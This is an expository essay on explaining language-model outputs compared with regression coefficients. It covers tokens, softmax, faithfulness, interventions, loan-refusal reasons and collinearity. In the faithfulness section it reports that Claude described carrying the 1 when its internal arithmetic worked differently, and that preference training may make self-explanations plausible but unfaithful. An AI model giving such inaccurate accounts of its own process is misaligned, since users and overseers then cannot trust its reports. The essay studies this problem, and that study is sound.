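# Explaining what a language model outputs, compared with explaining a statistical model through its coefficients

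## What does it mean to explain an output, and how does a language model produce one?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and by repeating this it can produce an answer, an essay or a piece of software. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers. Training on enormous collections of text sets these numbers, so engineers don't choose them individually. The people who build the models usually cannot tell from the numbers why a model gave a particular reply.

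Statisticians have long had a better way to explain simpler models. A regression predicts a quantity, such as a house price, from a few measured inputs. Each input has a coefficient, a fixed number for how much the prediction changes per unit of that input when the others stay the same. An analyst can use the coefficients to see what each input added to the prediction. Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, argues that language models are statistical models too, because they depend heavily on data and generate text partly by chance. It is therefore natural to want a similar explanation of their outputs. What would count as one depends on what the person asking wants to know and how the model produced the text.

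### Three requests in one

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked a version of Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Someone who asks for an explanation of that answer may want to know why the model produced "Austin" and not another word, whether Austin is right, or why Austin, and not Houston, is the capital of Texas. Facts about the model would answer the first question, an atlas the second, and a history of Texas the third.

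The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), distinguished two kinds of why-question. Some assume that something is so and ask what brought it about. Others, which Hempel called epistemic, ask for reasons to believe that it is so. Hempel added that a good explanation always gives such reasons too, because showing why we should have expected an event also gives us a reason to think it happened. For a language model, the event is the output. A complete explanation of why the model produced "Austin" is therefore excellent evidence that it did, but it is evidence that Austin is the capital of Texas only if it shows that the model used a process that tends to get capitals right.

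Users often care most about whether the output is correct. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives the example of a tool that writes spreadsheet formulas from plain-language requests. Its users need to know what the formula does, and an account of the underlying network may only confuse them. Confusing these kinds of explanation can cause harm, though. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were.

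Scientists who analyze a model to learn about a disease or an economy want to know why the world is as the model predicts. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) treats this as a further step, which needs an argument connecting the model to the phenomenon. Without extra assumptions, scientists can learn only about associations, not causes, even from a sound argument.

The comparison with regression coefficients concerns why a model gave one particular output. An explanation has to work for false outputs as well as true ones, since an invented citation has causes just as a real one does. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) distinguish explaining a single piece of generated text from explaining an entire model, and both from using a model to explain a dataset. They add that the audience matters.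 A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs a different explanation from a programmer who wants to add a snippet of code to a project.

### From prompt to text

*GPTs for Those Who Know and Love OLS* (Bilinski, Goldwasser and Ali, 2026) explains the process to statisticians with an unfinished sentence, in which a little girl and boy give treats to "a furry, friendly" something. The software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "jumping" may become "jump" and "ing". Each model can read and write only a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 200,000 for its later GPT-4o. The model predicts the next token from its context, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has generated so far. The context has a maximum length, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 and 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.

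The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. In GPT-3, each list has 12,288 entries. The lists pass through a stack of layers, grouped into 96 blocks in GPT-3, and each block updates them in two steps. First, an attention step updates each token's list by adding a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. The model computes these weights anew for each text. A feedforward step then transforms each token's list separately. These intermediate lists are the model's activations, and they depend on the text. Training sets the model's parameters, 175 billion numbers in GPT-3, which stay the same from one prompt to the next.

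After the last block, the model takes the list at the final token's position and computes from it a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one, which makes it positive, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one. For a token i with logit zᵢ, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

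where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "dog" 40%, "cat" 30% and "guinea" 10%. "Dog" is then four times as likely as "guinea". Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to sixteen to one. Doubling it takes the square root, and "dog" is only twice as likely.

Up to this point nothing is random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as deterministic functions, and the same context with the same parameters gives the same probabilities, rounding errors aside. Chance enters afterwards, when the software draws one token according to those probabilities. (It can also take the likeliest token every time, a policy known as greedy decoding.)

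The software appends the drawn token to the context and runs the model again. If it drew "guinea", the context now ends in "a furry, friendly guinea", and the next token is almost certain to be "pig". After "pig", the most likely token may be a special one that marks the end of the text, and when the software draws that token, it stops generating text. A model is called autoregressive when each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next.

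The probability of a whole output follows from the chain rule of probability. Write x for the prompt and y₁ … y_T for the T tokens of the output:

p(y₁ … y_T | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the output tokens before it. If "guinea" has a probability of 10% and, to make up two more figures, "pig" has 98% and the end marker has 90%, the probability that the reply is exactly "guinea pig" is 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 9%. Most of the uncertainty is in the first draw. If the model had drawn "dog" instead, every later prediction would have started from a different context.

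### Text about reasoning is still text

Many current models write at length before they answer. This text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and Bilinski and colleagues credit it with substantial gains on complex tasks, particularly in mathematics. A trace can look like a log of the computation. In fact it comes out of the same loop as everything else, one drawn token at a time. If r is the trace and a the answer, the chain rule gives

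p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

The second factor lets the answer depend on the trace, which is part of the context by the time the model produces the answer. The formula doesn't determine how strongly the answer depends on the trace, or whether the steps in the trace match anything that happened in the layers, so both questions have to be tested by experiment.

When a user asks for an explanation after the answer, the model generates it the same way it generated the answer. Sarkar points out that the explanation comes from another run of the model, as a series of next-token predictions that suit the request. Sarkar also says the explanation cannot reflect the earlier computation if the model has no access to information about that computation while generating the explanation. That conclusion depends heavily on the condition about access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own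 Computations* (2025) raises a similar concern, that models' explanations of their decisions may bear no relationship to the computation behind them, but treats access as an empirical question. It tests whether models can be trained to describe their own internals, and to do so better than explanation methods that rely on a different model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two, since an explanation can easily have one property without the other.

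Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one that computed the rough size of the total and another that determined its last digit. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, but it isn't the one the model had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

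The case also shows why matching outputs is a weak test of an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's internal ones. Carrying the 1 is only behaviorally faithful on this sum, because it gives the model's answer through different steps. It is a correct way to add, but that doesn't make it a faithful explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a valid argument for the right answer.

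Human readers are poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation if they understood the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a prediction. The system highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when the prediction is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. For a judge considering a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

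Language models are especially prone to this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes their self-explanations as plausible by default, and suggests that training on human preferences, in which people pick the replies they like better, could make those explanations less faithful.

Not everyone accepts that faithfulness is what matters. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the complaint that models "cannot explain themselves" wrongly equates explaining with tracing a mechanism. It points out that people have no access to the workings of their brains either, and that we want them to give reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer. This seems right about what people usually want. But such reasons bear on whether the answer is correct, and the judge could not learn from them whether the defendant's postcode had affected the prediction.

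Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, rather than stop once they find a counterexample. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have to measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

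### Changing something to see what happens

Many of those proxies involve an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input, a reasoning step or an activation to see how the output changes. In the Dallas example, Anthropic's researchers kept the question the same but replaced the activations for "Texas" with those for "California". The output switched from "Austin" to "Sacramento", as one would expect if the model had worked out the state from Dallas and then the capital from the state. If the model had merely memorized "Austin" as the answer to the whole question, the output should not have changed in this way.

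The random draw complicates such comparisons. If someone changes one word of a prompt and gets a different reply, either the new word or the draw may be responsible. Running both versions many times, or comparing probabilities instead of replies, shows the change's average effect. A counterfactual question is more demanding because it asks what this particular reply would have been with a different prompt but the same random draw. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) stresses that this is a separate kind of question, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, and offers a way to answer it.

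The method draws tokens in another way, called the Gumbel-max trick. The software adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, but the randomness is now a list of numbers that one can store and reuse.

If the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities above, "dog" has −0.92 and "guinea" has −2.30. Suppose the random numbers are 0.1 for "dog" and 2.3 for "guinea". The totals are then −0.82 and 0.00, so the model outputs "guinea" if no other token scores higher. Changing "furry" to "barking" might raise the probability of "dog" to 95% and cut that of "guinea" to 1%, giving logits of −0.05 and −4.61. With the same random numbers, the totals would be 0.05 and −2.31, and the model would output "dog" instead.

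Usually nobody has kept the random numbers for an existing text, so the 2024 paper works backwards from the text to values that could have produced it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this idea to student writing. It changes the target score in the prompt and replays the random numbers to produce a version that stays close to the original but should earn a different mark. The answers depend on the method for turning random numbers into draws, because methods that agree on every token's probability can still disagree about what a particular reply would have been.

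## How do coefficients explain the output of a statistical model, and where do they mislead?

In a regression, one line of arithmetic shows what the output would have been with a different input. The model multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results to a constant, the intercept. For a quantity such as a house price, the coefficients are usually chosen by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors. Least squares suits probabilities poorly because, as Bilinski and colleagues point out, its predictions can fall below zero.

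Logistic regression avoids the problem by predicting log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds can take any value, and the formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)) turns them back into a probability between zero and one. This formula is the softmax function for two outcomes, one of which has a logit of zero. To fit the model, software searches for the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

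### One applicant, worked through

Suppose a lender has fitted the following model to its past loans. The numbers are invented, and the debt ratio is the share of income that goes to repaying debt.

log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.5 × (years in job) + 3.0 × (debt ratio)

An applicant has missed two payments, has been in the same job for one year and has a debt ratio of 0.4.

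| Input | Applicant's value | Coefficient | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −2.0 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| Years in job | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Debt ratio | 0.4 | 3.0 | +1.2 |
| Total | | | 0.3 |

Log-odds of 0.3 correspond to a probability of about 57%. If the applicant had missed no payments, the total would be −1.3 and the probability about 21%.

The coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to an odds ratio of exp(0.8), or about 2.2, because adding 0.8 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by that factor. Each missed payment therefore multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, whatever the applicant's job or debts.

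The probability of default, however, changes by a different amount with each missed payment. For this applicant, the first missed payment raises it from 21% to 38%, and the second raises it to 57%. A fifth would add only about 7 percentage points, because the probability would already be 87%.

Nor do contributions add up on the probability scale. With all three inputs at zero, the model gives a probability of 11.9%, and with the applicant's real values it gives 57.4%, a difference of 45.5 points. Changing one input at a time from zero to its real value moves the probability by 28.2 points for missed payments, −4.3 for years in job and 19.1 for the debt ratio, which makes 43. Starting from the real values and setting one input at a time back to zero gives effects that add up to about 53. The share that belongs to missed payments therefore depends on what else has already changed. (Shapley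 values, a kind of importance score, deal with this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could change.)

### From contributions to reasons for refusal

Lenders in the United States have to break decisions down in a similar way. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, a lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. Disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough, but it must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even when the applicant may not see what that has to do with credit.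 The commentary therefore gives faithful reasons priority over plausible ones, in the terms of the previous section.

The commentary lets the lender choose the method but describes two that are acceptable. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, taken either over all applicants or over those who only just passed. Credit scores usually give more points for lower risk, so a below-average score on a factor corresponds to an above-average contribution to the log-odds of default in the loan model.

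Suppose applicants average 0.5 missed payments, four years in their job and a debt ratio of 0.3, while those who barely passed average 0.5 missed payments, two years in their job and a debt ratio of 0.4.

| Input | Applicant's contribution | Excess over all applicants | Excess over those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Years in job | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
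| Debt ratio | +1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The main reason for refusal is the short time in the job if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but the missed payments if the comparison is with those who just passed. The commentary allows either answer. The job even appears to count in the applicant's favor in the first table, where the contribution of −0.5 compares one year in the job with none. So although the coefficients are fixed, any claim about which input mattered most also depends on a baseline, the set of reference values the applicant is compared with.

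These requirements still apply after some recent changes. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). It also amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons for refusal.

### Five properties of a coefficient

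The loan model's coefficients make good explanations because of five properties:

1. Their contributions add up exactly. The intercept and the three contributions make 0.3, with no unexplained remainder, meaning no part of the output without a named cause.
2. They predict what a change of input will do. Taking away both missed payments lowers the log-odds by 1.6, and anyone can work this out without running the model again.
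3. They are the same for every input. A missed payment adds 0.8 for every applicant, so someone who has learned the coefficients from one case can use them in the next.
4. They attach to variables that people can name. An applicant can check the number of missed payments and dispute it.
5. They come with an estimate of uncertainty. If the coefficient of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.1, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.0, and the odds ratio is somewhere between 1.8 and 2.7.

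An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. Dividing the applicant's 0.3 equally among the three inputs would give shares that add up to 0.3, but those shares wouldn't show what the model would output if the applicant had paid on time.

The uncertainty estimate describes only how much a coefficient would vary if the lender had drawn a different sample of borrowers, assuming the form of the model is right. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026), discuss a rough check on whether there is enough data. The check divides the number of events or non-events, whichever is smaller, by the number of values the model has to estimate. The loan model has four such values, so a thousand loans with 80 defaults would give a ratio of 20. A well-known rule of thumb is that the ratio should be at least 10, though later research found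 that some models need a higher ratio and others a lower one.

### Curves, products and trees

The loan model assumes that the tenth year in a job lowers the log-odds as much as the first, which is hard to believe. An additive model drops this assumption and replaces each coefficient with a curve:

log-odds of default = intercept + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(years in job) + f₃(debt ratio)

The curve for years in job might fall steeply at first and then level off. The contributions still add up exactly and belong to named variables, and statisticians can draw a band of uncertainty around each curve. To predict the effect of a change, one reads two points off a curve and subtracts. The only thing lost is the single number for the effect of each extra unit, because an extra year now has a different effect on a new employee than on a long-serving one. The epidemiologists Westreich and Greenland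 (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, favor such curves for many medical questions, and worry that researchers avoid them because a table has room for only one number per variable.

Additive models can't represent an input whose effect depends on another input, so statisticians often add a term for the product of the two. If the loan model had an extra term of 1.0 × (missed payments) × (debt ratio), each missed payment would add 0.8 plus the debt ratio to the log-odds, or 1.2 for the applicant above. The coefficient of 0.8 would then describe only people with no debt. Westreich and Greenland therefore advise researchers to shift their variables so that zero is a common value. In their example, they subtract 40 from everyone's age so that the coefficients describe 40-year-olds instead of newborns. The terms still add up exactly, but the product term depends on both inputs, and there is no obvious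 way to divide its contribution between them.

The path through a small decision tree explains its output. A tree might check whether an applicant has missed at least two payments, then whether the debt ratio is above 0.35, and refuse anyone who meets both conditions. It would refuse the applicant above, who could see that a debt ratio of 0.3 would have changed the decision. The same tree applies to everyone and uses named variables. But the debt ratio affects the decision only for people who have missed at least two payments, so it has no fixed effect per unit, and a tree doesn't ordinarily come with standard errors.

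### What a coefficient leaves open about the world

The coefficients explain the model's predictions, but they don't necessarily describe what causes default. A model can predict well and still have coefficients that lead people to the wrong action. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had kept their risk low.

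Adding an input to a model can even change the sign of a coefficient. Lipton gives the example of vaccination and flu, which some made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose half the population is old. Among old people, 20% of the unvaccinated and 10% of the vaccinated catch flu, and among young people, 4% and 2% do. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups. But if 80% of old people and only 10% of young people get vaccinated, 9.1% of all vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 6.9% of the unvaccinated. A regression on vaccination alone would give it a positive coefficient, as if it caused flu, and adding age would make the coefficient negative.

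Adding every relevant variable doesn't solve the problem, as Westreich and Greenland show with a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. In their example, age affects smoking, HIV infection and strokes, and smoking affects HIV infection and strokes. The researchers fit a logistic regression with HIV, smoking and age as inputs. Medical papers usually report the coefficients from such a model side by side in their second table, and readers tend to assume that they all mean the same kind of thing.

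Even if a regression model is correct, its coefficients may not all measure the same kind of effect. In a logistic regression of stroke on HIV, smoking and age, the coefficient for HIV is its total effect on the log-odds of a stroke, for people of the same age who smoke the same amount. The coefficient for smoking is only part of smoking's effect. Smoking also causes harm by making HIV infection more likely, and the regression excludes that part by holding HIV fixed. The coefficient for age excludes any effect age has through smoking or HIV. Treating all three coefficients as total effects is called the Table 2 fallacy.

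The loan model's coefficients can be misread in the same way. If heavy debts cause people to miss payments, the debt ratio's coefficient of 3.0 leaves out the harm that debt does through those missed payments. A borrower who pays off debts might therefore reduce the real risk of default by more than the coefficient suggests.

The coefficients for smoking and age become more misleading if an unmeasured factor, such as stress, affects both smoking and strokes. The coefficient for HIV is still right, but the one for smoking now includes some of the effect of stress. If age and stress both make people smoke more, then among people who smoke the same amount, the older ones will tend to be less stressed. Holding smoking fixed therefore creates a link between age and stress, so the coefficient for age also includes some of the effect of stress. But the researchers had to hold smoking fixed to get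 the effect of HIV right.

Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo point out that a single regression adjusts all its coefficients for the same set of variables, although each causal question may need a different set. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to regression for medical researchers, concludes that estimating the effect of a different cause generally requires a different model.

Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo also discuss how odds ratios can change when a new variable enters the model, even if that variable is not a confounder. Suppose half of all borrowers have steady incomes, half don't, and missed payments are equally common in both groups. Among borrowers with steady incomes, the risk of default is 10% without a missed payment and 20% with one. Among the others, it is 50% without a missed payment and 69% with one. The odds ratio is 2.25 in each group. For all borrowers together, the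 risk rises from 30% to 45%, which is an odds ratio of only 1.88. The correct coefficient for a missed payment would therefore be 0.81 in a model that includes steadiness of income and 0.63 in a model that omits it.

The coefficients still explain the output. The applicant's score was 0.3 because of the four terms in the table, regardless of what causes people to default. But the coefficients can mislead when someone uses them as advice. Lipton notes that people can improve the debt ratio in their credit rating by requesting higher credit limits while spending as much as before. Their rating improves, as the coefficients predict, but they are no more likely to repay.

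### Inputs that move together

Even as descriptions of a model, coefficients can be arbitrary when inputs carry almost the same information, which statisticians call collinearity. Suppose the lender adds last month's debt ratio to the model, and for nearly everyone it is close to this month's. A model with coefficients of 3.0 for this month and 0 for last month predicts almost exactly the same defaults as one with 1.5 and 1.5, or one with 5.0 and −2.0. For an applicant with a ratio of 0.4 in both months, the contributions are 1.2 and 0 in the first model, 0.6 and 0.6 in the second, and 2.0 and −0.8 in the third. Each pair adds up to 1.2, but last month's debt has no effect in the first model, counts against the applicant in the second, and counts in the applicant's favor in the third.

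The standard errors give some warning of collinearity. In a linear regression with two inputs whose correlation is ρ, collinearity multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1 / (1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.95, the variance is about ten times as large as with no correlation, and the standard error is about three times as large.

The more general problem is the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well but support different explanations of the outcome. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses contradict one another about a crime. A lender who trains one model and explains its decisions to applicants may never find out that another model, just as accurate, would have led to different reasons.

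In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when some inputs are collinear, no ranking of the inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking agrees with the importance scores of the model it describes, a stable one is the same for every model that the training procedure might have produced, and a complete one puts every pair of inputs in order. The theorem assumes that for any two collinear inputs, at least one possible model scores the first higher and at least one scores the second higher.

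To prove this, suppose one model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income. To be stable, it must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that scores debt higher. Putting debt first would make it unfaithful to the other model.

How much this matters depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds whenever two correlated inputs play interchangeable roles in the data and training is partly random and favors neither input. They list three exceptions: the inputs are uncorrelated, the procedure always produces the same model, or the algorithm inherently favors one input.

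An ordinary logistic regression falls under the second exception, because fitting it to the same records normally gives the same coefficients every time. But a different sample of borrowers would have given different coefficients. Caraker and colleagues tested the effect of sampling with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. When training used no random sampling of rows or columns, 50 runs on the same data produced identical rankings of the inputs. When they fixed the random seed and trained each of 50 models on a different 80% of the data, 45 pairs of inputs had unstable rankings, and the least stable pair changed order about half the time.

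They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight inputs. Five were correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and the other three were uncorrelated. They trained 25 boosted-tree models and used Shapley-based scores to calculate the main reason for each refusal. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which model the lender used. The most common switch was between salary and bonus.

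On real loans from the company Lending Club, by contrast, the rankings were perfectly stable. The data covered 32,581 loans and included three pairs of correlated inputs. In one pair, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, so no model ranked credit history above it. Correlated inputs therefore change order only if they are also about equally important. Such changes seem to be common. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that changed order in more than a tenth of the models. These models were also boosted trees, trained with random sampling, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to regressions.

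Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importance scores over many models and reporting a tie when two inputs can't be separated. In the loan simulation, averaging over 25 models gave every refused applicant a stable main reason. They consider such a ranking defensible for regulatory reports. That is doubtful, because a lender uses one model to refuse people, and the CFPB's commentary requires reasons that describe the factors the lender's own system scored. An average that includes 24 models the lender never used might not describe those factors. Their advice for people who need to understand one particular model fits the commentary better. They recommend also giving that model's own scores, with a warning that they are unstable.

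A table of coefficients with standard errors lets readers leave some inputs unranked, because wide intervals show where the data are too imprecise to establish their order. But many comparisons then go unresolved. When Caraker and colleagues tested a method that ranks two inputs only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

### Thousands of coefficients

The loan model has three inputs, but real models may have thousands. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) accepts that a program could turn the largest contributions into a sentence, such as one saying that someone is likely to get diabetes because of high sugar intake and a large body mass index. For a small model, this might give a reasonable picture. But the essay asks, "what if the model had a million features?" Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs and each moves the log-odds by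 0.01, some up and some down. The total could easily come to 1, but any four contributions would account for at most 0.04 of it, so a notice with four reasons would be accurate but almost useless.

Lipton makes this point as part of a wider argument against the idea that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. He suggests that, in the strictest sense, we understand a model if we can work through every calculation for an input in a reasonable time. By that standard, a linear model with enough inputs or a deep decision tree is less transparent than a small neural network. A looser standard requires only that each input and coefficient make sense separately. Linear models often fail this too, because engineers improve them with inputs that are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton does grant linear models one advantage, that we understand how they learn. Mathematicians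 can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

One reply is that people don't have to do the calculations themselves. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their outputs. One such question is how few inputs would have to change to reverse a decision. For a linear model whose inputs are all yes or no, a program can answer this in a moment, even with ten thousand inputs. It calculates how far changing each input would push the score towards the other decision, then makes the most effective changes first until the decision flips. For neural networks in general, no comparably fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The paper proves that linear models and decision trees are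 strictly more interpretable than neural networks by this measure, but it doesn't find linear models clearly more interpretable than decision trees, or the reverse.

This answers Lipton only in part, because a fast answer isn't necessarily one that a person can understand. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a user with a limited vocabulary and limited time. The model's concepts must have the same meaning as the user's, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the user can follow. The paper's example is a rule with a thousand conditions, which may be well defined even though nobody could understand it.

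Lenders can shorten the list of inputs with the lasso, a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand in the first place. But collinearity limits the lasso because, as Caraker and colleagues point out, it tends to keep one input from each correlated group and drop the others. An applicant might read that salary was decisive and bonus irrelevant, when a slightly different sample would have produced the opposite result.

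Obscure inputs are probably a bigger problem than numerous ones. With 10,000 coefficients, the contributions still add up exactly, and a computer can still calculate how any change would affect an applicant's result. But if the decisive input is a product of three transformed variables, the lender can calculate its contribution precisely and still be unable to explain it in the letter to the applicant.

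## Why does a next-token predictor have no coefficients for the words it reads?

A language model's inputs are words, which anyone can name, whereas a lender may struggle to name an obscure input. Unlike modern language models, some simple text predictors give each word a fixed weight, so a table like the loan applicant's can explain their output. Starting with these simple predictors makes it easier to see why modern models work differently.

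### From counts to word weights

An n-gram model counts how often each word follows a short sequence of words. Suppose its training text contains "furry, friendly" 200 times, and "dog" comes next 80 of those times. The model then gives "dog" a probability of 80/200, or 40%. The two counts explain the prediction completely, and a skeptic could look up the 80 sentences.

Predicting the next word from counts stops working as the context gets longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, so most long contexts never occur in the training text. The counts for "furry, friendly" also don't help predict what follows "fluffy, friendly".

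A log-linear model gets around this by giving weights to separate words. Bilinski and colleagues present it as multinomial logistic regression, which extends the loan model from two outcomes to one for every word in the vocabulary. The input can be a "bag of words", a record of how often each word occurs in the context. Each possible next word y then gets a logit:

logit of y = b(y) + Σ β(w, y) × (number of times w occurs)

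where the sum runs over the words w, b(y) is an intercept, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose "furry" has a coefficient of 1.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "alligator". Each "furry" in the context then multiplies the odds of "dog" over "alligator" by exp(1.0), or about 2.7, whatever the other words are.

These are real coefficients, but they need more careful interpretation than the lender's. Adding 1 to the coefficient of "furry" for every possible next word would leave all the probabilities the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So the coefficients can explain why "dog" is more likely than "alligator", but the coefficient of "furry" for "dog" means nothing by itself. Larger models require the same care. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a language model as a classifier over its vocabulary and notes that one must choose a token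 to explain before computing anything.

The log-linear model predicts badly. It treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same input because they contain the same words. Separate inputs for each position would distinguish the two sentences, but each word would still have a fixed effect at each position, whatever the other words were. Bilinski and colleagues conclude that language doesn't have the linear structure such a model needs.

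### The last step is still a regression

Current language models are mostly transformers, the type of neural network with the attention and feedforward steps described earlier. A transformer ends with the same regression. Let h be the list of numbers at the final token's position after the last block. For every token y in the vocabulary, the model has a fixed list W_y of the same length, and it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

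logit of y = h · W_y = h₁ × W_y₁ + h₂ × W_y₂ + …

In GPT-3 this sum has 12,288 terms. If it had three, h might be (2, −1, 0.5) and the list for "dog" might be (0.5, −0.3, 0.2). The logit of "dog" would then be 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. If the list for "cat" were (0.4, 0.2, 1.0), its logit would be 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1, and "dog" would be exp(1.4 − 1.1), or about 1.35, times as likely as "cat".

The entries of W_y are coefficients in the full sense, because they are the same for every prompt and their contributions add up exactly. But they apply to the entries of h, which have no names. It is as if the lender's form had 12,288 unlabeled boxes that another program filled in after reading the whole application.

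The output layer gives no reason to expect that we could label each entry of h by checking which texts make it high. If someone rotated h and every W_y in the same way, all the logits would stay the same. For example, h = (3, 4) and W_y = (1, 0) give a logit of 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (0, 1), and the logit is still 3, although every entry has changed. So the output layer allows a meaningful feature to lie along any direction in the space, not only one that lines up with a single entry.

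There may also be far more features than entries. Only 12,288 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in a space with 12,288 dimensions, but a vast number can be nearly so. Two directions chosen at random there typically have a cosine of about 0.009 in size, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A model can therefore store many features in the same list with little interference, and each entry then holds a small part of many features. Bilinski and colleagues use this fact to explain why a model can add a token's position to its meaning in one list instead of keeping two. (Methods for separating the features again come up later, with the tracing of internal computation.)

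### Why "good" has no fixed weight

Even perfect labels for h would not give coefficients for words, because the model computes h from the whole context. A toy sentiment score with two words shows the problem.

| Words in the text | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −2 |

Adding "good" to an empty text raises the score by 2, but adding it after "not" lowers the score by 1.5. No single coefficient for "good" can match both changes. The midpoint, 0.25, would be off by 1.75 each time.

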